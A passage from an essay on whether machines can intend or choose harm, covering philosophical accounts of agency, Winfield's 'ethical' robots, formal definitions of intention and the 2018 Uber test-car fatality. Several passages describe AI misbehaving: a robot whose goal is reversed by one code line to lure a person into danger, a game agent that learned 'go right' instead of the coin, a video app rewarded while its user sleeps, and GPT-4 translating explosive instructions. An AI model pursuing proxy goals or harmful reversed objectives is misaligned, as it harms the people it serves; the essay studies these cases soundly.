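John Searle, the philosopher best known for arguing that running a program is not enough for understanding, thought McCarthy's claim absurd. In a 1983 passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he calls it his favourite exaggerated claim about computers. He once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listed three. Searle said he admired McCarthy's courage.

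Searle's more serious point is that what we call a machine's beliefs get their meaning from us. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, explains this by distinguishing external from internal intentionality, where "intentionality" means being about something. A map has external intentionality, since it is about a city because people made it and read it that way. A person's belief that the shop is shut has internal intentionality, since it is about the shop without anyone having to read it that way. If a thermostat's states are like the map, "too cold" describes how we use the device, and the device itself has no beliefs.

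McCarthy and Searle disagree less about thermostats than their exchange suggests. Both denied that a thermostat understands anything, but they differ over whether belief requires understanding. If Searle is right, the kitchen robot has no goals of its own, and the goal of a clear floor belongs to its owner or maker. The robot then doesn't literally choose to pick up the spoon, let alone to hurt the child.

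Searle's argument is weaker against a robot that updates its own internal map. The camera and software, not the engineer, put this morning's spoon on the map, and the robot steers by the map whether or not anybody reads it. A defender of Searle can reply that the map's meaning is still borrowed from the engineer, who built the system that makes it. But then the defender needs to explain why the origin of a map-making system should matter so much, when human beings also owe theirs to a history they did not choose.

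### Looking inside the machine

Realists about representation hold that a system either has representations or lacks them, however well we predict its behaviour. They have to explain what a state must do to count as a representation. Ward (2026) discusses this demand, which goes back to the philosopher William Ramsey, in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. The system has to use the state as a representation. It isn't enough for the state to correlate with something in the world, as rust does with damp.

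An engineer could look for such a state in the kitchen robot. Suppose its memory holds a pair of coordinates that change when someone kicks the spoon and that guide the wheels and gripper. If she changed the coordinates by hand and the robot then drove to the wrong place and closed its gripper on nothing, that would be strong evidence that the coordinates represent where the spoon is. If she searched the whole memory in the same way and found no state that depended on whether anybody was getting hurt, she would have good evidence that the robot does not represent harm.

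Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that an agent's goals must fit together to some degree, and that realist accounts usually leave this requirement out. Dennett's account meets it automatically, because he attributes goals only where behaviour forms a coherent pattern. Realists instead identify representations inside the system, and a system can have several representations of goals without acting as if it had a single set of priorities.

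This can go wrong if the kitchen robot has a second goal, which is to keep five toys on the floor for the child. The robot puts a wooden block in the bin because the block is on the floor, takes it out again because only four toys are left on the floor, and starts over. Each movement serves a goal that an engineer could find represented in the machine, but by evening the robot has achieved neither goal.

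In an April 2026 summary, Shea says that an agent needs mechanisms that trade its goals off against one another in a fairly stable way. His example is someone at a buffet who wants both food and his friends' good opinion, and so doesn't gorge himself. The trade-offs need not be perfectly coherent, since people are often inconsistent. Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, and thinks it matters more as a system's ways of pursuing goals become more complex, because one action can then undo another in more ways.

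Shea is writing about what makes an AI system an agent, but his argument also bears on harm. Suppose the engineer adds a scream detector and a goal of minimizing screams. If nothing relates this goal to tidying, the robot may let go of the child's hand when she screams and seize it again as soon as she stops. Unlike the tactical bomber, who weighed the deaths against the value of his target, the robot would not have weighed her distress against the state of the floor and decided that the floor mattered more. To accept harm for the sake of something else, a machine would need both a representation of the harm and some way of making that kind of comparison.

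### Norms of the system's own

There is a stricter tradition, which starts from living things. On the theory of Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, as Longin summarises it, a minimal agent has to meet three conditions:

- *Individuality.* The system marks itself off from its surroundings, without relying on an observer to draw the line.
- *Interactional asymmetry.* The system is the source of its activity and adjusts its relation to the environment, instead of only being pushed around by it.
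- *Normativity.* The system regulates what it does according to norms that it generates itself, so that its actions can succeed or fail by its own standard.

A single cell can meet all three. A bacterium keeps rebuilding its own membrane and the rest of its machinery, and it needs food to do so. When it swims towards sugar, reaching the sugar is in a plain sense good for it, because without food it will eventually fall apart. The kitchen robot doesn't depend on a clear floor for anything. Spoons on the floor are a nuisance to the family, but the robot will last just as long with them there.

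Barandiaran and his colleagues doubt that artefacts meet the conditions they set. Longin thinks AI systems do, because they have identifiable hardware and software, they use energy to change their surroundings, and their makers program them to reach a goal, such as a high reward or a low error. His argument is least convincing on norms, because he reports that the norms must come from the system itself but then counts goals that people have programmed in.

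A robot that drove to its charger when the battery ran low would come closer to maintaining itself, since charging keeps it running. It would still not repair its own wheels or build its own gripper. Whether that matters depends on why we wanted norms. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, points out that calling something an agent introduces ideas of purpose and norm that causal explanations usually do without, so anyone who uses the word in science must explain where the norms come from. Self-maintenance explains this well for bacteria. An engineer's specification explains it for robots, but then the norms seem to be the engineer's.

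Even on the strict account, being an agent doesn't imply being able to choose harm. A bacterium that infects a child may be an agent with norms of its own, and it may kill her, but like the kitchen robot, it has no concept of a person.

### List's test for free will

Christian List approaches machines from a question that sounds far more demanding, which is whether they could have free will. He means something quite down to earth by it. On his account a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

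1. *Intentional agency.* It acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. *Alternative possibilities.* It sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
3. *Causal control.* Its beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

On List's view, a fixed program could meet the second condition even though its exact internal state settles what it does next. He argues that a system's possibilities depend on the level at which we describe it. A description of every logic gate in the kitchen robot leaves only one next step open, but a description of its goal and its map of the floor fits many arrangements of the gates, some of which lead to the spoon and others to the fork. He thinks that free will needs alternatives only at the level at which we describe agents.

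List tests for causal control by considering two cases that did not happen. In his example, he raises his arm in a committee meeting because he intends to vote yes. Without the intention he would not have raised it, and with the same intention in slightly different circumstances he still would have. The exact state of his neurons is a worse explanation, because many other states would have had the same result.

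List judges whether a system meets the conditions by asking what best explains its behaviour. In his first version, from late 2024, he asked whether it is "explanatorily indispensable" to see the system as an agent that chooses and controls its actions. In the March 2025 version he uses a less strict test. He asks whether there are good explanatory reasons to see the system that way, and says that the agent view should explain it better than the alternative. By this standard he denies free will to thermostats and simple chess computers. We can describe a chess program without mentioning choice, as a rule that assigns one next position to each position on the board.

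Reben's robot also fails List's conditions, because it has no beliefs or desires that could make a difference to where the needle goes. Its program computes a result, and the result starts the motor. This explains everything the robot does, so describing what it wanted would add nothing to the explanation.

For the kitchen robot, the answer depends on how it works. If it follows a page of rules, such as "drive to the nearest object and close the gripper", it is in the same position as the chess computer. If it plans its routes with a large neural network, and nobody can explain its behaviour by following the calculations, the best explanation may well be that it went round the chair to get to the spoon. In that case, List would have reason to credit it with free will. The stricter 2024 wording would make this harder to establish, because somebody might always find a workable explanation that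 left out goals.

One objection is that the test makes free will depend on our ignorance. The program with the secret seed was never deciding anything, so it lost no free will when Ben worked out how to predict it. But would the kitchen robot lose its free will when engineers learned to read its network? List has an answer, at least for complex systems. Even if we had a complete account of someone's neurons, their intention to vote would explain just as well why they raised their arm. But List also says that a system qualifies if it is so complex that other explanations are "practically infeasible", and what is feasible depends on our tools.

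Suppose the robot does have free will in List's sense. List thinks that free will and consciousness don't require each other, and that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well as free will. The robot could therefore seize the child's hand freely and still not have chosen to hurt her. The states that made the difference were a goal about the floor and a representation of an object on it, and we would cite the same states if the robot had picked up a spoon.

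### Changing what the actions do

Computer scientists have tried to define agency in a way that can be measured. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents roughly as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly can block water as well as any valve, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

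Their smallest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can aim left or right, but the floor is icy. With probability *p* it ends up where it aimed, and otherwise it slides the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability *q*, and otherwise in the left-hand one. A mouse that aims right gets the cheese if it goes right and the cheese is there, or if it slips left and the cheese is there instead:

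P(cheese, aiming right) = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Kenton and colleagues set *p* at 0.75 and *q* at 0.9. Aiming right then gives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and aiming left gives the remaining 0.30. The table shows what happens if an experimenter moves the cheese or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

| Change | *p* | *q* | Aim right | Aim left | Better aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
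| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese usually on the left | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Ice usually reverses the aim | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

If the mouse learns about each change and switches to the better aim, it is acting to get the cheese. If it keeps aiming right whatever the experimenter does, it may simply have a habit of turning right, which happened to work at first.

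The test works even for a system with only two possible outputs, like Reben's arm. Kenton and colleagues point out that a rival definition, which is based on how far a supposed goal lets us compress the description of a system's behaviour, struggles in such cases because there is so little to compress. Their own test only requires changing the effects of the outputs. If someone replaced the needle with the wire brush from Reben's scalp massager, the arm would tickle people instead of drawing blood, but the program would presumably select "down" just as often.

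Thermostats fail the test too. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat still switches on the cooler when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. But its designers would have wired it the other way round if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of many systems that learn by trial and error, because the training process adapts to the effects of the system's actions, while the finished system generally doesn't once training stops.

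Likewise, if Reben had learned before building the robot that his needle would only tickle, he would probably have looked for a sharper one, because he wanted a machine that could injure people. The robot and Reben together pass a test that the robot fails alone, because Reben's choice of needle depended on whether it could injure someone.

A kitchen robot that kept learning could pass the test by itself. If someone moved the bin, or rewired the gripper so that "close" opened it, the robot would fail for a while and then adjust. We could then repeat the experiment, changing only the harm, by putting a padded glove on the child so that the grip no longer hurts her. If the robot seizes her hand as readily as before, hurting her was not its goal.

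That result would not show whether the robot had foreseen the injury. A machine that predicted the pain but gave it no weight would behave just like one with no information about pain, with or without the glove. To tell the two apart, an engineer would have to look inside the machine for the prediction.

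## Robots that steer by a danger score

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) describe a small wheeled robot they built. It simulates the result of each move it could make, scores the danger to others, and uses the scores to decide what to do, such as driving into another robot's path to keep that robot out of a hole. The kitchen robot had no state that represented danger to others.

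### How the robot scores danger

Winfield and his colleagues explain the idea with a person and a robot near a hole in the ground. The robot simulates each of its four possible moves and scores the danger to itself and to the person separately, on a scale from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), where a low-speed collision scores 4.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
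| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | They collide before the person reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

If every move is equally safe for the person, the robot takes one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the move with the lowest danger score for the person. In this case it drives ahead right, even though this means a collision and two other moves would have been safe for the robot.

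Nobody was at risk in the experiment, because the hole, a 60-centimetre square, existed only in software and a second robot, H, stood in for the person. H could not detect the hole, so it drove straight towards it. The rescuing robot was called A, after Asimov. Every half second, a laptop linked to A simulated about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds into the future. With so many moves to score, the team replaced the hand-written table with formulas. One formula favoured moves that took A towards its own goal. A stronger formula, which applied only when the simulation showed danger, favoured moves towards the robot at risk.

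On its own, A steered around the hole every time. In every run where H was heading for the hole, A left its course and came close enough to set off H's obstacle avoidance, which turned H away.

### Two robots in danger

The team then sent two stand-ins towards the hole at once, both from the same distance. In 33 runs, A saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times, and neither 14 times.

In some of the failures, A dithered. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) explains that A could change its decision every half second because its simulation never stopped running. In one run, A could easily have reached one of the robots, but both went into the hole. The successes were largely due to noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place or time, so the simulation sometimes showed danger for one of them first, and A headed for that one.

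A person in A's position could pick one. Choosing at random would have worked for A only if it drew once and kept to the result, because a new draw every half second would have sent it back and forth as before. The team could have added a rule for breaking ties, but chose not to because they thought such a rule should be based on ethics rather than engineering.

### Why Winfield calls it an "ethical zombie"

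In a video described in the World Economic Forum's *How to build an ethical robot* (2016), Winfield says the robot behaves well because of its programming, not by choice. He calls it an ethical zombie. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), he says the name fits because hard-coded rules compel the robot's decisions and it cannot justify them afterwards. He isn't using "zombie" quite as philosophers do, since no one would mistake the robot for a person and neither reason is about feeling.

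Winfield told Elektor that something can be ethical even though people programmed it to be. He thinks adults can choose whether to behave ethically, but his robots can't.

A's inability to justify itself is a limitation, but its following a program is a weaker reason to deny that it chooses. Science News Explores' *Teaching robots right from wrong* contrasts A, which "has no idea that a choice even exists", with a robot from Matthias Scheutz's laboratory at Tufts University. When someone tells Scheutz's robot to walk off a table, it refuses and says that this is unsafe, but it walks once the person promises to catch it. This robot can give a reason and respond to new information, yet it follows a program just as A does. If programming alone ruled out choice, neither robot would be choosing. It is more useful to ask what "danger" stands for inside the machine.

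### One changed line of code

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) show how small the difference is between a robot that protects people and one that works against them. They used two humanoid robots, 60 centimetres tall. One stood in for a person playing a guessing game with two buttons on the floor. Moving onto the correct button earned a reward, and moving onto the wrong one earned a penalty. The other robot was the player's assistant and knew which button was correct.

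The assistant had five options. It could do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button. For each option it predicted where both robots would end up, on the assumption that the player would go wherever it pointed. It then scored each robot's position by its distance *d*, in metres, from the wrong button:

*q* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button, 0.5 a quarter of a metre away, and 0.92 half a metre away. The assistant took the option with the highest total value if the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2. Vanderelst and Winfield changed its behaviour by altering only the line that calculated the total.

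| Version | Total value | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The player's *q* | Pointed to the correct button if the player was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise did nothing |
| Competitive | The assistant's own *q* | Walked to the correct button, blocking the player if she was going there too |
| Aggressive | Minus the player's *q* | Pointed to the wrong button if the player was heading for the correct one, and otherwise did nothing |

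The aggressive assistant gained nothing for itself and never went to the correct button. Vanderelst and Winfield still don't credit it with malice, which they think requires high intelligence and probably exists only in humans and great apes. They worry that a dishonest manufacturer, a careless user or a hacker could make the same change to a robot whose actions matter more. They think this risk raises serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into driverless cars.

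Reversing the goal of a robot that steers by a danger score is so dangerous because its program already predicts which outcomes people would want to avoid. The kitchen robot with its goal reversed would only scatter spoons across the floor, and Reben's arm has no score to reverse.

### Three moves and their scores

An example shows what reversing the preference changes. Suppose Ann is walking down a hallway towards an open cellar hatch with a robot standing next to it. The robot can wave her away, stand still, or beckon her forward. It predicts that she will pass safely if it waves her away, trip on the edge if it stands still, and fall into the cellar if it beckons. It gives these results danger scores of 0, 4 and 10. Waving or beckoning takes 1 point of effort.

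The protective version gives each move a value of minus the danger minus the effort. The reversed version adds the danger instead of subtracting it.

| Move | Danger to Ann | Effort | Protective value | Reversed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave her away | 0 | 1 | **−1** | −1 |
| Stand still | 4 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| Beckon her forward | 10 | 1 | −11 | **9** |

The protective robot waves Ann away. The reversed robot beckons because beckoning has the highest danger score. If someone shut the hatch, all three moves would score 0 and the reversed robot would stand still to save effort. It would also stand still if standing still scored 10 and beckoning scored 0. The danger score determines what the reversed robot does, unlike the child's pain, which made no difference to what the kitchen robot did.

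### Two formal definitions of intention

Computer scientists have proposed definitions of intention that we can apply to both versions. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that you intend an outcome only if you would have acted differently had your action not affected that outcome.

Their definitions use expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each result is. EU(*a*) is the expected utility of action *a*. EU(*a*′ | *O* as under *a*) is the expected utility of a different action *a*′ if something else guaranteed that the outcomes *O* would be the same as under *a*.

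They count an *action* as intended if the agent performed it, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to do better:

EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*a*′) for every available *a*′

An agent *intends to affect* the outcomes *O* by doing *a* if there is a set *O*′ that includes *O* and satisfies

EU(*a*) ≤ the highest EU(*a*′ | *O*′ as under *a*)

and no smaller part of *O*′ satisfies it. In words, once the outcomes in *O*′ are guaranteed, some alternative is at least as good as what the agent did, and the guarantee has to cover all of them. The alternatives come from a reference set, which may be just doing nothing.

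Finally, an agent *intends to bring about* a particular result *o* if it intends to affect *O*, thinks that *o* could result from *a*, and thinks that no other possible result *o*\* would be better:

EU(*O* = *o*) ≥ EU(*O* = *o*\*) for every possible *o*\*

This last condition deals with a surgeon whose risky operation kills the patient. She intended to affect whether the patient lived, but she didn't intend the death, because she thought survival was possible and better.

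By these definitions, the reversed robot intends a danger score of 10. Beckoning is worth 9. Standing still is worth only 4, but it would be worth 10 if a score of 10 were guaranteed. The guarantee is therefore needed to make standing still the better choice. The robot predicts no other result from beckoning, so the final condition holds too. The protective robot intends a score of 0 for the same kind of reason. Waving is worth −1, but standing still would be worth 0 if a score of 0 were guaranteed.

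Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on this work. In their simplest version, an agent intends to cause an outcome with one action if guaranteeing that another action would also cause it would make the other action just as good. Their full definition also takes account of chance. It compares policies, which are rules for what to do given what one observes, across "settings", which are the different ways that chance may turn out. An agent that follows policy π intentionally causes *O* in setting *e* if there are an alternative policy π′, a set of outcomes *Y* that includes *O*, and a set of settings *W* that includes *e*, such that

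EU(π) ≤ EU(π′ | *Y* as under π in the settings *W*)

and neither *Y* nor *W* can be made smaller.

Both definitions give the same answer for the three moves, but they can differ when chance is involved. Suppose there is one chance in ten that Ann is wearing headphones and will fall into the cellar whatever the robot does. Otherwise, beckoning makes her stumble, which scores 6, and standing still lets her pass safely. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the reversed robot intends the fall and not the stumble, because the fall's score of 10 is the highest it thinks possible. On Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends only the stumble, because it can cause the stumble but can't influence the fall. This second answer seems right. Ward and colleagues raised the problem using the example of a video app that earns a reward whenever its user keeps watching, including when the user has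 fallen asleep.

Ward and colleagues also offer a test that does not require us to know what the system values. Let Γ(*M*) be the policy that a system adopts in environment *M*. The system intended the outcomes *Y* in the settings *W*, provided again that neither can be made smaller, if

Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M* with *Y* fixed as under π in *W*)

To apply the test, we guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. If the reversed robot detected that Ann was already in the cellar, it would stop beckoning. Ward and colleagues prove that this test agrees with their full definition for systems that always find the best policy and change policy only when they gain by it. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, if at all.

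### What the number is about

The reversed robot therefore intends the outcome that its engineers labelled "harm". Whether it intends *harm* depends on which variables belong in the model, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show with a runaway trolley. Someone diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it hits a man and stops before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the person intended to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the person also intended his death.

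The same thing happens at the hatch. The robot calculates its danger score from where Ann will be. We can add a variable for her injury, which results from the fall but doesn't affect the score. If we guaranteed the injury and nothing else, beckoning would still be worth 9 and standing still 4, so the robot would still beckon. On either definition, then, it does not intend the injury. It does intend the injury if we instead treat the injury and the score as a single variable.

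Ward and colleagues say we should use the agent's own model of the world. The robot's model contains positions and a number, but no injuries. Like Oedipus, the reversed robot acts under a different description from ours, because it intends something that is in fact harmful without intending it as harm. We could confirm this by putting a thick mattress at the bottom of the cellar. The score would still be 10, and the robot would still beckon. If Ann reached for a hot stove, the robot would do nothing to encourage her, because the stove is not in its model.

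It is harder to find out what is in a system's model from its behaviour alone. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive. It did so, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive. This does not establish that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make it, although a naive reading of their test would imply that. They point out that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named the explosive. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the added sentence may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful.

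### The programmer's meaning

A critic may go further and say that the danger score means nothing to the robot. Suppose an engineer takes the reversed program, renames "person" as "ball" and "danger" as "success", and uses it to guide golf balls into a hole. The robot runs the same calculations, now for a harmless purpose. The critic would conclude that the programmer must have given the score its meaning of harm at the cellar hatch.

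This is Searle's objection to the thermostat, applied to harm. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises a similar point that the philosopher Manuel Velasquez made about companies. He argued that people have intrinsic intentionality because their beliefs and purposes exist in a conscious mind, while a company has only "as-if" intentionality because we describe it by analogy with a person or decide to treat it as one. On this view, the reversed robot only behaves *as if* it intended harm.

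The golf example is strong evidence against the label, but it doesn't prove that the robot's states have no content. In both jobs, some of its states track an object's position and heading, and the robot uses those states to guide its movements. But nothing in the program represents the object as a person or the hole as bad for her.

### Dretske on learning

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), the American philosopher Fred Dretske argued that a state can gain a meaning of its own through learning. In his account, a state inside an animal happens to correlate with some condition in the world. Acting on that state brings good results when the condition holds, so the animal learns to act on it. The state now controls behaviour *because* of what it indicates. According to Dretske, this gives it the function of indicating that condition, so it can be wrong about whether the condition holds.

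In one of his examples, a bird eats a poisonous monarch butterfly, gets sick, and afterwards avoids butterflies that look like monarchs. If it avoids a harmless species with similar markings, it has made a mistake, whether or not anyone has assigned a meaning to its brain states.

The robots of Winfield and his colleagues don't meet the requirements of Dretske's account. Programmers connected the danger score to the robots' movements before the robots had encountered any danger, so the robots did not learn what the score indicates.

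A robot that did learn might not learn what its trainers intended. Ward and colleagues discuss an AI agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. Its trainers thought they were teaching it to get the coin, but it had learned to go right. An agent trained with coins in many different places did go after the coin. Similarly, a robot penalised whenever someone fell might learn to detect holes, screams or sudden downward movement. A sniffer dog trained with rewards becomes very good at finding bombs, but it recognises them by smell and has no idea what a bomb does.

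To teach a robot about harm, trainers would have to separate harm from its usual signs. Their examples could include people who are badly hurt but silent, children who scream with laughter, and vaccinations that hurt but do good. They would then need to test whether the robot could apply what it had learned to new people and new dangers. If it could, a critic might still object that the engineers chose the penalties, but the robot could be recognising harm for itself, just as a sniffer dog recognises a smell for itself even though its handler chooses the rewards.

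A better reply is that getting sick is bad for the bird, while a penalty is not obviously bad for a robot. That is a reason to doubt that harm matters to the robot and perhaps, if Véliz is right about feeling, that the robot fully understands harm. It is a weaker reason to deny that the robot's learned state is about harm. If a robot had a state that is about harm and someone reversed its preference, the formal definitions would imply that it intended to hurt Ann, not just to produce a high number.

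### Defining harm for a planner

An engineer might prefer to write down what harm is. Long before Winfield built his robot, the computer scientists Weld and Etzioni asked in *The First Law of Robotics (a Call to Arms)* (1994) how to formalise the rich, informal notion of harm, and how a program could avoid harmful actions without impractical amounts of computation. They also asked how it should resolve conflicts between its goals and avoiding harm, and when it should stop a person from harming herself.

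Their approach gives a planning program some conditions that it must never disturb and others that it may disturb temporarily, as long as it restores them before it finishes. For the robot at the hatch, a condition might be that Ann stays on the ground floor. This approach needs no single definition of harm, but it protects people only from what someone thought to list. If Ann wanted to fetch wine from the cellar, the robot would have to stop her, because the condition does not distinguish between falling down the hatch and using the ladder.

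A list like this is useful for safety, but it doesn't give the planner an understanding of harm. The people who write the list must already know what hurts Ann and what she wants, and the program can check whether a condition holds without information about why it matters.

### Moor's grades of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor proposed a scale for comparing machines like these. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor (2009) distinguishes four grades:

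- *Ethical impact agents* have good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. Even a digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner arrive on time.
- *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design, as when a cash machine checks that it gives out the right amount of money.
- *Explicit ethical agents* can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can find reasonable solutions when principles conflict.
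- *Full ethical agents* make ethical judgements and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the main example.

In the Robohub article, Winfield places his robot in the explicit grade. He argues that it reasons about ethics because it simulates the consequences of its moves and then applies a rule about harm. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom he consulted, agreed that the robot could attend to one kind of moral consideration, namely consequences.

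Winfield's robot fits better at the upper end of Moor's implicit grade than in the explicit one. Moor's explicit agents have general principles that they adjust or interpret to fit different situations. Winfield's robot had one rule and a pre-programmed model of one arena, and when two other robots needed help at once, it often helped neither. It predicted much more than a cash machine does, but its designers built in its ethics in much the same way.

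The aggressive assistant belongs at the same level. Moor says that implicit agents can be unethical too, such as a computer that sends spam because of a virus. He calls this a built-in vice. He doesn't think we need to punish robots that aren't full ethical agents, because we can hold them causally responsible and then repair or reprogram them. An engineer could repair the aggressive assistant just by deleting a minus sign.

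## The test car that killed a pedestrian

The robots that steered by a danger score worked in laboratories, where they put nobody at risk. By 2018, Uber was using public roads to test cars that also predicted collisions and planned around them. On the evening of 18 March, one of these cars killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing her bicycle across a wide street in Tempe, Arizona. KPBS (2019) gives her name as Elaine Herzberg.

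The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system, and an Uber employee sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not assign blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's records. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is detailed enough to separate what the software selected that evening from what people had decided beforehand.

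### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was walking towards that lane from the median on the car's left, where there was no crosswalk. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The later classifications came from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path |
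|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, but not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
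| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

At 1.5 seconds before the impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, but the car did not brake. One second later, it sounded a warning and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The car was going 39 miles per hour when it hit Herzberg. It had slowed somewhat, but mainly because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

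### Why the software did not predict a crossing

The software repeatedly selected a label for Herzberg, and each label affected where it predicted she would go. Uber's engineers had written the rules that connected labels with paths:

- When an object's label changed, the software stopped using the record of where the object had been.
- It treated an unknown object as stationary.
- It generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and could assume the same of a bicycle.
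- It did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a person's movements, but only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

By 2.6 seconds before the impact, the sensors had tracked Herzberg for three seconds, long enough to establish that she was moving across the road. The software, which never labeled her a "pedestrian", then changed her label to "bicycle" and discarded her tracking history. A moment later, it predicted that the bicycle would travel along the next lane and pass safely beside the car.

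The engineers had good reason to expect people to cross the road outside crosswalks. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber also trained its operators with motorised dummies that simulated pedestrians. At the crash site, the median had a decorative brick path that looked like a place to walk, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk.

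### The one-second delay

Uber's engineers also defined an emergency as a situation where only very hard braking would prevent a collision, meaning a deceleration above 7 metres per second squared or a rate of change in deceleration above 5 metres per second cubed. They designed the software to hold off braking for one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car did not signal to her that it had begun.

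If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision, the car then braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. It did not brake as hard as the limits allowed just to make the impact less severe.

When the delay began, the car could no longer stop before reaching Herzberg by braking within the limits. She was about 22 metres away, and a car going 43 miles per hour needs about 27 metres to stop at 7 metres per second squared.

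Streetsblog (2019) wrote that the car "realized" it could neither stop nor swerve in time, but did not sound the alarm until 0.2 seconds before the crash. The engineers had chosen this delay in advance for every emergency of this kind, although the wording suggests that the car itself withheld the warning. They were worried about false alarms, which was reasonable because a car that brakes violently for no reason can cause a crash.

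But Uber had also disabled a safeguard, the Volvo's own emergency braking. It switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

### The operator and the company

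Uber's plan for emergencies relied on the operator, whom Streetsblog names as Rafaela Vasquez. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked there again about six seconds before the impact and did not look up until about one second before it. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, which displayed the route and let operators log unusual events. The tablet recorded no interaction at that time, but a video service's records showed that her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

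The NTSB said an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react in time to prevent the crash. It concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road.

It also found that Uber had made this failure more likely. People are poor at watching an automated system that rarely goes wrong, and they tend to get worse at it as the system gets better. Uber had put two people in each car, but about five months before the crash it began testing with one. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings. It had no safety division, and its head of operations served as safety manager without any experience in safety management.

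The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

People at Uber made decisions that affected how likely the car was to hit someone like Herzberg, though none of them chose her as a victim. They could foresee that pedestrians would cross mid-block and that an experimental system would make mistakes. They could weigh that risk without knowing who would be crossing on 18 March.

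### Did the car choose to hit her?

The car's software had something like goals, such as following its route and avoiding obstacles. It also kept an up-to-date model of the road, which it used to plan its movements. This goes some way toward meeting Pettit's standard for agency.

However, the software first predicted that something would be in the car's way only 1.5 seconds before the impact. Driving on before then was therefore not a choice to hit something, just as it would not be for a driver who wrongly believes the road ahead is clear.

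The last 1.2 seconds are harder, because the software then predicted a collision and the car still did not brake. A human driver who saw that she was about to hit someone and deliberately waited a second would have to justify the delay. She might have decided that a sudden stop was too risky, or she might not have cared. Either way, she would have been deciding what to do about a person in front of her.

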